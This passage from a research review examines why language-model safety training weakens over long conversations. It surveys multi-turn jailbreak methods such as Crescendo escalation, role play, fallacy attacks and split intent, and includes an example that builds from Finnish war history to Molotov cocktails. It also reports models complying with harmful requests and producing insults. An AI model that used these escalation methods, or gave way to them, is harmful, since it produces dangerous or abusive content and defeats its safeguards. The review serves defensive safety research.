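The comparison doesn't show that the concession itself caused the change. The control conversation in that example has no earlier exchange, so any previous discussion of chemistry might have had some effect. The researchers also chose substances for which models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. For requests that models almost always refuse, compliance could be much lower than 83% and could rise by less.

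### An assigned role

A user or developer can tell a model to play a character, and later messages address that character. "What do you think of him?" is an ordinary question, but a model playing a bigot might answer it with abuse. If the instruction to play the bigot came fifty turns earlier, a check on only the latest message can't detect the risk.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ameet Deshpande and colleagues as evidence that assigning a persona can make a model's output more toxic. It also cites research on conversations in which models expressed threats and other social harms in neutral-looking language that a toxicity classifier may miss.

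*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) measured the ratio of a model's toxicity in a role to its toxicity without one, for the same prompt and social group. Dictator roles had higher ratios than other roles, with clear increases for Qwen and DeepSeek but little change for Tencent's Hunyuan. Baidu's Ernie had high ratios for every type of role because its toxicity without a role was almost zero. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would be a tenfold increase that most readers wouldn't notice.

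The effect of a role may fade in a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others consisted of everyday tasks. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions after each cut, so they could measure the effect of length without holding a new conversation for every question.

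At the start of a conversation, models told to play a role answered more harmful questions than models without one. As the conversation continued, they refused more of these questions and behaved increasingly like models without a role. The role instruction was still in the model's context, because even the longest conversation, at about 110,000 tokens, was well within the model's limit.

A long history therefore made the models safer in this respect, but in the interviews they also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. The role faded during everyday tasks and, to a lesser extent, in the interviews, where the questions were meant to keep the character in play. An attacker who kept repeating the original instruction might slow the fading. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured refusals, so we don't know whether a model playing an abusive character would become more polite over 100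 rounds.

### Intent spread over harmless messages

Sometimes no message contains the harmful goal. The attacker sends several requests that each have an ordinary use, then combines the answers. A better classifier for single messages wouldn't solve this, because two people could send the same message for different reasons.

Reading the whole conversation helps only if it contains all the pieces. In session splitting, the attacker gets them from separate conversations, so a monitor would have to connect those conversations to detect the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues describe three methods that do this but didn't test any of them.

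*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* points out that attackers can hide harmful instructions in a web page or document that the model retrieves during a conversation. A check on the user's messages would miss these instructions.

Evidence for this form also concerns harmful compliance. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, multi-turn conversations drew more harmful replies than single messages did. The user in those conversations was simulated, and it followed a plan and adapted each message to the previous reply. None of these studies shows a model producing abuse from harmless-looking pieces. It seems possible, since the people in Dinan and colleagues' experiment used earlier messages to imply insults they never stated, but those insults came from people, not a chatbot.

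### SafeDialBench

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, each with 3 to 10 turns. Human annotators wrote the user's messages, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM wrote the assistant's replies. The annotators used seven strategies, which only partly match the five forms.

| Strategy | General idea | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Rely on the model to stay in character | Assigned role |
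| Topic change | Move slowly from harmless to harmful content | Gradual movement |
| Probing question | Raise the sensitivity of the questions step by step | Gradual movement |
| Reference attack | Disguise the subject with neutral descriptions and pronouns | Spread-out intent |
| Scene construct | Present the request as protective or beneficial | None |
| Purpose reverse | Use negation or reversal to obscure the request | None |
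| Fallacy attack | Argue from false premises | None |

The last three strategies depend mainly on how the attacker presents a request, so they could also work in a single message. Fallacy attacks, purpose reversal and role play were the most effective in the main analysis. Topic change and reference attacks had little effect on average scores.

The benchmark measures three abilities: detecting unsafe content, handling it properly and staying consistent under pressure. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave each reply a score from 1 to 10 for each ability, and the lowest score in a conversation became its overall score. A score below 7 counted as a successful attack.

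One of the six safety categories, "aggression", covers insults, threats, contempt, rude language and similar content. Average scores in this category varied little among the 18 models that the researchers tested in both languages, as the next table shows. They tested the nineteenth, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, only in English.

| Ability | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 6.64 (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 6.96 (DeepSeek-R1) |
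| Handling | 7.28 (o3-mini) | 7.87 (Yi-34B-Chat) |
| Staying consistent | 6.65 (DeepSeek-7B-Chat) | 7.32 (MoonShot-v1) |

For 16 of the 18 models, the detection score was lowest for aggression. In this category, the judge was instructed to assess whether the model recognised and resisted "adversarial attacks", using criteria such as spotting manipulation and maintaining a defence, but not whether the reply was insulting. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that models are especially bad at recognising insults and threats, or of how often they produced toxic language.

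In one published example of toxic language, an attacker asked during a role play for derogatory remarks about people who have affairs with married partners. The model gave a brief warning, then vulgar insults. A single example shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

In Cao and colleagues' results for aggression, 15 of the 18 models scored higher for consistency than for detection. This conflicts with their conclusion that consistency is the weakest ability across all models, which would suggest that models recognise an attack but eventually give in to pressure.

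The ranking of models is unreliable too. In the main results, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.60%, and ChatGPT-4o had the lowest. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions and used 50 conversations per category, ChatGPT-4o had the highest average rate of the 17 models they reported, with 79% for aggression. The models listed as safest also differ between versions of the abstract. The 2026 conference version by Cao and colleagues lists Yi-34B-Chat and GLM4-9B-Chat, while another version lists Yi-34B-Chat, MoonShot-v1 and ChatGPT-4o.

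Safety scores under the fallacy attack fluctuated for three turns and then fell after the fourth, especially for ethics and aggression. The growing history may have caused the drop, but the annotators were steering towards harmful content, so the later messages were probably harder to answer safely. The models also had to continue conversations that contained another model's replies, so a model that would have refused at turn 2 might be given a history at turn 5 that showed it cooperating.

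### ADVERSA and refusals that hold

In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an attacker model pursued each of five harmful goals once against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for up to ten rounds. The goals involved fraud, malicious code, misinformation and privacy, and none required toxic language. Each target model built its own conversation history, and the study scored its compliance after every round.

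The same three models served as judges. They scored each reply from 1 for a firm refusal to 5 for complete, usable help, with 2 for a softer refusal and 3 for general information. An attack succeeded if at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher.

| Model | Conversations in which it gave way | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 1 and 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 2 |
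| All | 4 of 15 (27%) | Average 1.25 |

Three of the four successful attacks needed no earlier conversation. GPT-5.2 was the only model to refuse first and then comply, after the attacker reframed the request. The other 11 conversations lasted the full ten rounds without success. Their scores varied at first but settled between 1 and 2 in rounds 6 to 10, so the models' refusals held and in some cases grew firmer.

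ADVERSA's results may differ from SafeDialBench's because the conversation histories differed. In ADVERSA, a model that refused early had its own refusals in its context at every later round, and these may have made another refusal more likely. The repeated attempts may also have made the attacker's purpose obvious. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The sample is also very small. With 4 successes in 15 conversations, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 52%, so the differences between the three models could easily be due to chance. Even if a quarter of the conversations without compliance in the first two rounds eventually ended in it, a sample of 11 would show no such cases about 4% of the time.

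The judges agreed on all four successful attacks. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft. For example, GPT-5.2's first refusal in the conversation where it later complied received scores of 1, 2 and 1. Such disagreements wouldn't change the number of successes, but they make changes between 1 and 2 hard to interpret. The judges also read only the current reply, so they could have missed harmful help spread over several replies.

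Weaknesses in the attacker may have made the models look more resistant than they are. The attacker refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley describes these as 3 of 10 possible rounds, but the reported averages imply 41 rounds across Gemini's five conversations, so the refusals affected about 7% of rounds rather than 30%.

A more serious problem appeared in preliminary tests of up to 30 rounds. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to abandon its goal, thank the other model and copy its helpful tone. Owiredu-Ashley therefore shortened the main experiment to ten rounds and told the attacker not to mirror the other model. The long, courteous conversation had made a model trained for attacks more polite, the reverse of what worries developers of detoxified chatbots.

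## Why does protection learned on single messages weaken as history builds up?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT grows. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The statement concerned self-harm, not toxic language, and OpenAI gave no figures.

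Since chatting doesn't change the model's weights, something in the conversation itself must make the training less effective.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports one case in which the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh reply. When the researchers followed sampled conversations to the 101st reply, the share for Gemma-4-26B-A4B fell to 15%, the lowest in the study. A growing share of the user-side messages were safe as the conversations went on, but the assistant's replies didn't recover to match, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. The study rated safety and didn't measure toxic language separately.

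There are four main candidate explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we'd expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety training rarely includes long histories | Training on long conversations restores the protection |
| The history makes harmful text look ordinary to the model | The model's internal state for the same reply depends on what came before it |
| The model imitates patterns already in the conversation | Bad content leads to more bad content, whatever the length |
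| Early instructions lose influence | Rules in the opening instructions fade, but protection in the weights doesn't |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model might treat a harmful reply as ordinary after a long history because its training never included such a history.

### Circuit breakers against multi-turn attacks

Circuit breakers, a fine-tuning method that redirects the internal states behind harmful replies, are a useful test case because Andy Zou and colleagues developed them with single exchanges. Single-turn attacks that weren't part of the training succeeded against them only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead tested them with Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers.

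They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its circuit-breaker version with ten harmful goals, and planned 20 automated attempts for each goal on each model. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the replies. The attacker had up to ten turns and could go back and try a different message up to ten times. The table shows the success rates for all ten goals combined and for four individual goals.

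| Goal | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten goals | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| Manual for a petrol bomb | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Propaganda inciting violence against a group | 76.5% | 72.2% |
| Converting a firearm to automatic fire | 52.9% | 62.5% |

Circuit breakers worked well for the petrol bomb goal but lowered the overall rate by only ten percentage points. They made almost no difference for the propaganda goal, which comes closest to toxic language because a successful reply had to contain slurs, harmful stereotypes or dehumanising language. However, this abuse was aimed at other people, not the user, and the attacker had steered the model into writing it.

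The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% only roughly measures the effect of the extra turns. The two tests used different goals and judges, and Crescendo could retry failed messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the automatic judge's verdicts didn't always match their definition of success.

With 20 attempts per goal, each percentage should be a multiple of 5%. The circuit-breaker figures instead fit 83 successes in 153 attempts, so about 47 attempts seem to be missing from the count. If all of those failed, the success rate would be 41.5%, still about eleven times 3.8%.

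### The same reply after different histories

To find out why the circuit breakers failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the model's internal states for the same harmful reply after different amounts of conversation. They trained a probe to tell whether each state looked more like those for harmful text or those for harmless text. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input instead of the text.

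The researchers ran 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges through each model. For every token of every reply, they recorded the state at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained the probe on 80% of these states and tested it on the rest. It classified 99.7% of the test states correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the circuit-breaker model.

These accuracies are probably slightly inflated. The researchers appear to have divided the data by token, so neighbouring words from one reply could end up in both the training and test sets. Zou and colleagues had also fine-tuned the circuit-breaker model to separate these same two collections. Still, the probe could clearly distinguish harmful from harmless replies to single messages.

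The researchers then carried out five Crescendo attacks by hand, checked that each had succeeded, and applied the probe to the final replies. They varied k, the number of most recent turns that the model received. In symbols, they recorded

R(k) = M_ℓ(x_k)[T]

where x_k is the text of the last k turns, M_ℓ gives the states of model M at layer ℓ, and T picks out the tokens of the final reply. The final reply is always the same, so any change in its states must come from the earlier text.

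One of the attacks starts with the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939–40 and has four turns.

| k | What the model receives before the final reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the last question, "how did they make them?" |
| 2 | A question and answer about Molotov cocktails, then the last question |
| 3 | The above, preceded by a question and answer about homemade defences |
| 4 | The whole conversation, starting with how the Finns defended themselves |

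As k increased, the probe tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The biggest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, though not in the firearm conversation. With the full conversation, the states were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. When the researchers kept the reply the same but replaced the history with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose consistently.

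Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no message in a Crescendo attack looks harmful, so the model's states stay in a region typical of harmless text from one turn to the next. Refusal training and circuit breakers respond to states that look harmful, so neither takes effect. The mistake is understandable in the Finnish example, because after three questions about a war, "how did they make them?" is a reasonable history question that a student might ask with no bad intentions.

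### Turns or content?

In another test, the researchers removed the markers that show where the assistant's messages begin and presented the whole history as one user message. The probe gave nearly the same results. When the circuit-breaker model wrote a new reply, it refused the firearm attack, but the other four attacks still worked.

This makes sense because the program joins all the messages in a conversation into one sequence of tokens, and the markers between them make up a tiny part of it. In these five cases, the information in the context mattered, not its division into turns. A single-turn test could therefore reveal the same weakness if its one message contained a suitable history, but most test prompts are too short and blunt to include one. Putting everything in one message is also less practical for an attacker, who would have to write the model's earlier answers too.

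Another test masked the model's earlier replies, so that the final reply could draw on the user's messages but not on those replies. In some conversations, this raised the share of tokens classified as harmful, which suggests that the model's own harmless answers had helped make the final reply look harmless. In others, the share hardly changed, so the user's messages probably had most of the effect.

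These findings are less certain than the probe's accuracy suggests. All the results come from one model with 8 billion weights and a fine-tuned version of it. The detailed analysis covers only five conversations, all of them successful attacks, so it can't show whether failed attacks produce the same shift in the model's states. If they do, the shift can't be what makes an attack succeed. All five attacks also tried to make the model comply with harmful requests, not produce toxic language.

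Another difficulty, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the probe learned only from single-turn exchanges. It may be responding to some other difference between those exchanges and a Crescendo conversation. One check would be to put an unrelated chat of the same length before the harmful reply. If the probe still classified the reply as harmless, the cause would be the presence of a history rather than its content.

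### Internal states that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, carried out a similar check for a different property. They looked for a direction in the internal states of Gemma 3, a Google model, that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then measured how well it separated them as a conversation went on:

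margin = Σ [φ(q, a_true) − φ(q, a_false)]

Here φ is the score that a simple classifier gives to the model's internal state for an answer, with higher scores meaning "more factual". The sum covers all the questions. If a question's true answer scores 3 and its false answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3, so the model now represents the false answer as more factual.

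The researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Because the classifier still worked on unrelated questions in the same conversation, the long history had not simply made it unreliable.

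Most of the conversations came from other models or from scripts, so Gemma's states could change even when it hadn't written the earlier replies. This agrees with the result Bullwinkel and colleagues got when they put a whole conversation in one message. But a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model seemed to be taking part.

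Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the states change because a conversation cues the model to play a role. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the states swung back and forth as the two sides spoke. This looks more like switching between roles than a steady loss of protection.

The evidence is weaker for ethics than for factuality. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also flipped, but this happened in a game of "opposite day", in which the user had told the model to give the reverse of each correct answer. The direction may have reflected which answer was expected in the game rather than which was ethical. The researchers made their factuality test robust to this game before using it on the longer conversations.

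*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes a similar effect with harmful requests, in which internal states drift away from features associated with refusal during coordinated multi-turn attacks. So there is fairly good evidence that conversation history can change how a model represents the same content, but less evidence that this change causes the unsafe reply.

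### Too few long conversations in training

The training data for detoxification and circuit breakers consist mostly of single exchanges. If this is why protection fails, adding longer conversations to the data should help.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) provides some support from models that process both images and text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B responded safely to a harmful request in a single message, but when the researchers spread the same intent over four turns, it moved from neutral advice to unsafe instructions. After training on conversations of one to ten turns, the model kept refusing to give the harmful details. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), multi-turn training also made two somewhat larger models safer. Both studies concern harmful requests, not insults.

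An improvement after extra training doesn't prove that missing data caused the original problem, because more safety training of any kind might have helped. *SaFeR-Steer* partly addresses this by comparing its method with earlier ones based on single exchanges, which did worse over several turns. But the methods also differed in how they rewarded the model, so the longer conversations may not account for the whole difference.

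OpenAI's results suggest that safeguards don't have to weaken in long conversations. The company updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. This figure comes from the company's own tests and concerns mental health.

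A long history does not always make a model less safe. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models playing a character refused more harmful questions as the conversation grew, and in *ADVERSA* most refusals held for all ten rounds. If the only problem were that long inputs are unfamiliar, safety should have fallen in both cases. The gap in training probably matters most for particular kinds of history, such as a series of helpful answers leading towards a harmful one.

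### Instructions that lose influence

Companies that build chatbots often put rules such as "always be polite" in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts. As the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the context.

A long history could weaken protection through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.4% in one of 50,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly and can keep giving a large weight to an important instruction, so this arithmetic shows only why the prompt's influence could weaken.

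*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes such fading in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents whose system prompt first leads them to refuse dangerous instructions may accept them later as newer text accumulates. Its example comes from Moltbook, a community of AI agents. One case isn't enough to tell whether the system prompt's influence faded or the other agents' messages were persuasive.

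Fading instructions are a poor explanation for Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, because the protection they tested came from fine-tuning and the attack about Finland needed only four turns. Fading is also a poor explanation for failures of detoxification in the weights, such as preference tuning or the removal of a toxic subspace. But if a chatbot is polite only because of its system prompt, fading could leave it with little protection late in a long chat.

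### Imitating what is already there

Insults tend to follow insults in human writing, so imitation is a natural explanation for toxic language in a quarrel. Crescendo works by making every message look harmless, but an angry user's messages are openly hostile. A model that becomes rude in response may correctly represent them as insults and still continue the pattern.

Padhi and colleagues found that putting a harassing dialogue in Gemini's instructions greatly increased its insults, which is consistent with imitation. The same dialogue had no such effect on Llama, so imitation isn't automatic. Safety training could teach a model to recognise hostility without copying it.

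Imitation could also contribute to harmful compliance. A Crescendo history contains a series of helpful answers, and the model may continue by giving another. The masking test only partly supports this idea, because hiding the earlier answers made a clear difference in some conversations but not in others. The model also does not seem to need to stay consistent with its own past behaviour, because the attacks mostly still worked when its answers appeared in the user's message.

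### A formula for the tipping point

Two physicists at George Washington University have tried to express the influence of earlier content as a formula meant to predict when a model's output will "tip" from desirable to undesirable. A version of the work appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent the conversation so far (C), desirable output (B) and undesirable output (D) as vectors. They compare C with B and D using dot products, which multiply the matching numbers in two vectors and add the results. A dot product is larger when the vectors are longer and point in similar directions. If C·D is greater than C·B, the model produces undesirable output immediately. Otherwise it starts with desirable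 output, which then becomes part of the conversation and can change which dot product is larger.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, give the number of desirable outputs before the change as

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

rounded up to a whole number. For an invented example, let C = (1, −0.9), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.5). Then C·B is 1 and C·D is 0.65, so the prompt favours desirable output by 0.35. But B·B is 1 and B·D is 1.1, so each desirable output pushes the model towards undesirable output by 0.1. After four of them, the total push is 0.4, which outweighs the original 0.35, and the fifth output is undesirable. The formula gives (−0.35 / −0.1) × e^0 = 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

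Under the formula, a delayed change can occur only if B·D is greater than B·B, which requires D to be a longer vector than B. Otherwise, a model that starts with desirable output never tips. Content that resembles D brings the tipping point closer, and content that points away from D delays it. The theory therefore predicts that a conversation's content matters more than its length.

The main test used three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For six small models, the formula correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A method that averages 13 correct out of 18 would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage could be luck. When Johnson and Huo added a model with 12 billion weights, the formula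 was right in 19 of 21 cases.

A more serious problem is that their definition of success largely builds in agreement between predicted and observed immediate changes. To predict an immediate change, they let the model generate one token and checked whether the resulting state had a larger dot product with D than with B. They made the same comparison, after the same token, to decide whether an immediate change had occurred.

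As a more independent check, a language model classified the generated sentences by meaning. Its classifications matched the vector-based measure of undesirable output in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which shares most of its words with the false claim. The sentence labels also counted off-topic and repetitive text as undesirable, and small models often produce both.

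Johnson and Huo argue that safety training changes the vectors without removing the competition between them. None of the models in this test had safety training, so the results can't explain why such training becomes less effective. Johnson and Huo also cite a study of ten commercial chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which most gave harmful help as conversations escalated. But they had no access to those models' vectors, so they could only compare the general pattern with their theory.

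Huo and Johnson (2026) later extended the theory to several layers in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*. They acknowledged the "massive over-simplifications" of the earlier version, which treats the model as a single attention mechanism. In the extended version, extra layers delay the change because each one brings back some information from the original prompt. The solvable formula still uses one attention mechanism per layer and leaves out much of what a real model does.

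The most useful evidence for long conversations, which doesn't depend on the formula, comes from Johnson and Huo's analysis of 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The replies came from a Stanford University collection. Johnson and Huo used odds ratios to estimate how strongly three features of a conversation predicted an undesirable next reply. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

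| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable user message just before the reply | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

This supports the idea that bad content leads to more bad content. It fits less well with the explanation in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) that attention spreads too thinly. But the association could arise because some users kept returning to topics that the chatbot handled badly. The labels came from a study of delusional conversations, so the result may not apply to insults.

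Johnson and Huo go too far in concluding that the data rule out explanations based on length, because their analysis compares conversations with the same share of undesirable content. Suppose longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake leads to others. Length would then matter, but its effect would appear in the analysis as an effect of undesirable content. The same process could explain why safety kept falling in the conversations with 101 replies even though more of the user's messages became safe, since the assistant's earlier unsafe replies were still in the history.

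## Do interventions inside the model last over many turns?

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state as it writes, seems well suited to long conversations because it acts equally directly on every reply, while a system prompt may lose influence as text accumulates after it. In three 2026 papers that tested whether the effect lasts, steering usually outlasted an instruction given only once, but it sometimes weakened, and some methods made later replies repetitive. None of the papers measured toxic language over several turns or had a user try to defeat the steering. One steered against toxicity, but only in replies to single messages.

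### Steering and system prompts over 20 turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B towards five subjects, including islands, mathematics and negative criticism of art. They ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method. After an opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that would fit any topic. A language model gave each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it brought in the subject and one for fluency. A reply succeeded if both scores were at least 1.

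Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), tries to remove everything but the target from the steering vector. Suppose the target is islands, but most of the example texts about islands are travel advice. An older method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the plain difference between these texts and others, so its vector will push the model towards travel advice as well as islands. CCS keeps only the part of that difference that lies in directions where the island texts stand out more than the other texts do.

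The table compares the first three turns with the last three. Linear-AcT is another steering method, which transforms the states in several layers.

| Method | On subject | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
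| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted off the subject. With CAA, they stayed on the subject as often as before but became almost unreadable, so the vector was still affecting the subject. A detoxified chatbot could become rude again if it failed the way the system prompt did, whereas a failure like CAA's would leave it polite but incoherent.

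CCS's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, could be chance. Even if the 90 replies behind each figure were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −3.5 to 21.5 points. Some of the successful replies were also probably awkward, because a fluency score of 1 allows noticeable errors.

The comparison may be unfair to CAA. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its first-turn results, and only 65% of CAA's replies were fluent even in the first three turns. A weaker vector might have brought up the subject less often but kept working for more turns.

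### Ten turns with DIAL

*DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that calculates a new adjustment for every token. The developer supplies a written instruction and a level α. The network learns to imitate this combination of the model's own predictions:

P_α ∝ P_without^(1−α) × P_with^α

P_without and P_with are the probabilities of the next token without and with the instruction in the prompt, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The instruction has its normal strength at α = 1 and an exaggerated effect at α = 2. For example, if there are only two possible words and the instruction raises the probability of one from 10% to 30%, α = 2 raises it to about 62%.

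The researchers tested DIAL on Gemma-2-9B in conversations of ten separate requests. Two language models rated each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any rating is zero. A reply with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a reply without the concept scores 0 even if it is otherwise perfect. An average of 0.75 could therefore mean that half the replies scored 1.5 and the other half left out the concept.

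| Method | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL at α = 2 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model with the instruction at the start of its first reply | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

By turn 10, the two methods that used the instruction only once had almost no effect compared with an unsteered model, which scored 0.16 for the concept. DIAL still had some effect, but it had weakened too. From turn 2 to turn 10, DIAL scored 0.65 lower than when the researchers sent the same requests without the conversation history. Since the requests were the same, the conversation itself must have reduced the effect.

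The written instruction lost more than half its effect after a single exchange, which is surprisingly fast if the growing conversation history is the cause. The model may have treated the instruction as applying only to the first request. Xenos and colleagues asked for the subject "throughout your responses" in their system prompt, which may be why its effect faded less. When the DIAL researchers repeated the instruction in every message, the overall score at turn 10 was 1.34, or 1.47 when they also used DIAL. A developer who relies on a rule such as "always be polite" could try repeating it in every message too, which takes little effort.

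DIAL's original training used only single exchanges. The researchers trained a second version in which half the examples began with one to four earlier turns, unrelated to the request and 200 to 700 tokens long. The second version's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's was 0.75 at turn 10. The second version took about three times as much computing to train, but that probably doesn't explain the gain, because giving the original a second or third pass through its data changed its scores by at most 0.06.

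The improvement suggests that DIAL faded mainly because it hadn't been trained on long histories. But that training wasn't enough by itself, since the fine-tuned model in the table had the same kind of training and still scored only 0.12 at turn 10, because it received the instruction just once. The successful version combined training on longer histories with an adjustment at every token.

### Why steered replies start to repeat

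Xenos and colleagues attribute CAA's collapse to repetition loops, which they link to the internal states that the program stores between turns. To avoid reprocessing the whole history for each new token, the program saves two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention layer. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value carries the information passed to them. These saved vectors are called the KV cache.

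Steering changes the keys and values stored in the cache. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers added the vector at layer 21, so later layers calculated their keys and values from the altered state. By turn 20, the model was using altered keys and values from 19 earlier replies, and its new reply was steered too. If the vector slightly favours certain phrases, its influence can build up over the conversation even though its size never changes.

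The text itself can have a similar effect, because a language model tends to repeat phrases that have already appeared several times. To separate the two causes, researchers could clear the cache after each turn and recalculate it from the same text without steering. If the loops continued, the repeated words would be enough to explain them. The 20-turn test didn't include this comparison.

The model also chose the most probable token at every step, with no penalty for repetition, which makes a loop hard to leave. Chatbots that choose tokens partly at random might get stuck less often.

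### Steering against a bad system prompt

A detoxified chatbot has to stay polite under pressure, but nothing in the CCS and DIAL tests pushed against the steering. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, added pressure through system prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. They then tried to restore its good behaviour with three kinds of steering:

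- **Fixed steering** adds the same vector to every state.
- **Target steering** measures each state along the desired direction, such as honesty. If the state falls below a threshold, the program moves it to a set value. Otherwise it leaves the state alone.
- **Mirror steering** reflects states below the threshold to the other side, so the worst states move furthest. It also leaves the rest alone.

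Here is an invented example for politeness. The threshold is 0, fixed steering adds 4, and target steering aims for 2.

| State before steering | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (rude) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −6 (very rude) | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 (already polite) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Fixed steering changes the very rude state too little and the polite one too much. The other two methods adjust to each state, which a long hostile conversation might require.

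In the multi-turn tests, one copy of a model played the assistant, with the bad system prompt and steering, and an unsteered copy played the user. In 20 five-turn honesty scenarios, the assistant had to answer for a failure, such as publishing a secret access key, and the user asked about a different hidden detail each turn. In 40 ten-turn compassion conversations, the user was in distress and wanted support.

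The next table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from separate tests on single messages. Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the bad prompts, compared with 93 and 81 under good ones.

| Method | Honesty, single message | Compassion, single message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | 78 | Restored both traits; most repetition; replies became less coherent in the compassion test |
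| Target | 77 | 75 | Restored both traits; moderate repetition; stayed coherent |
| Mirror | 62 | 71 | Restored both traits; least repetition; stayed coherent |

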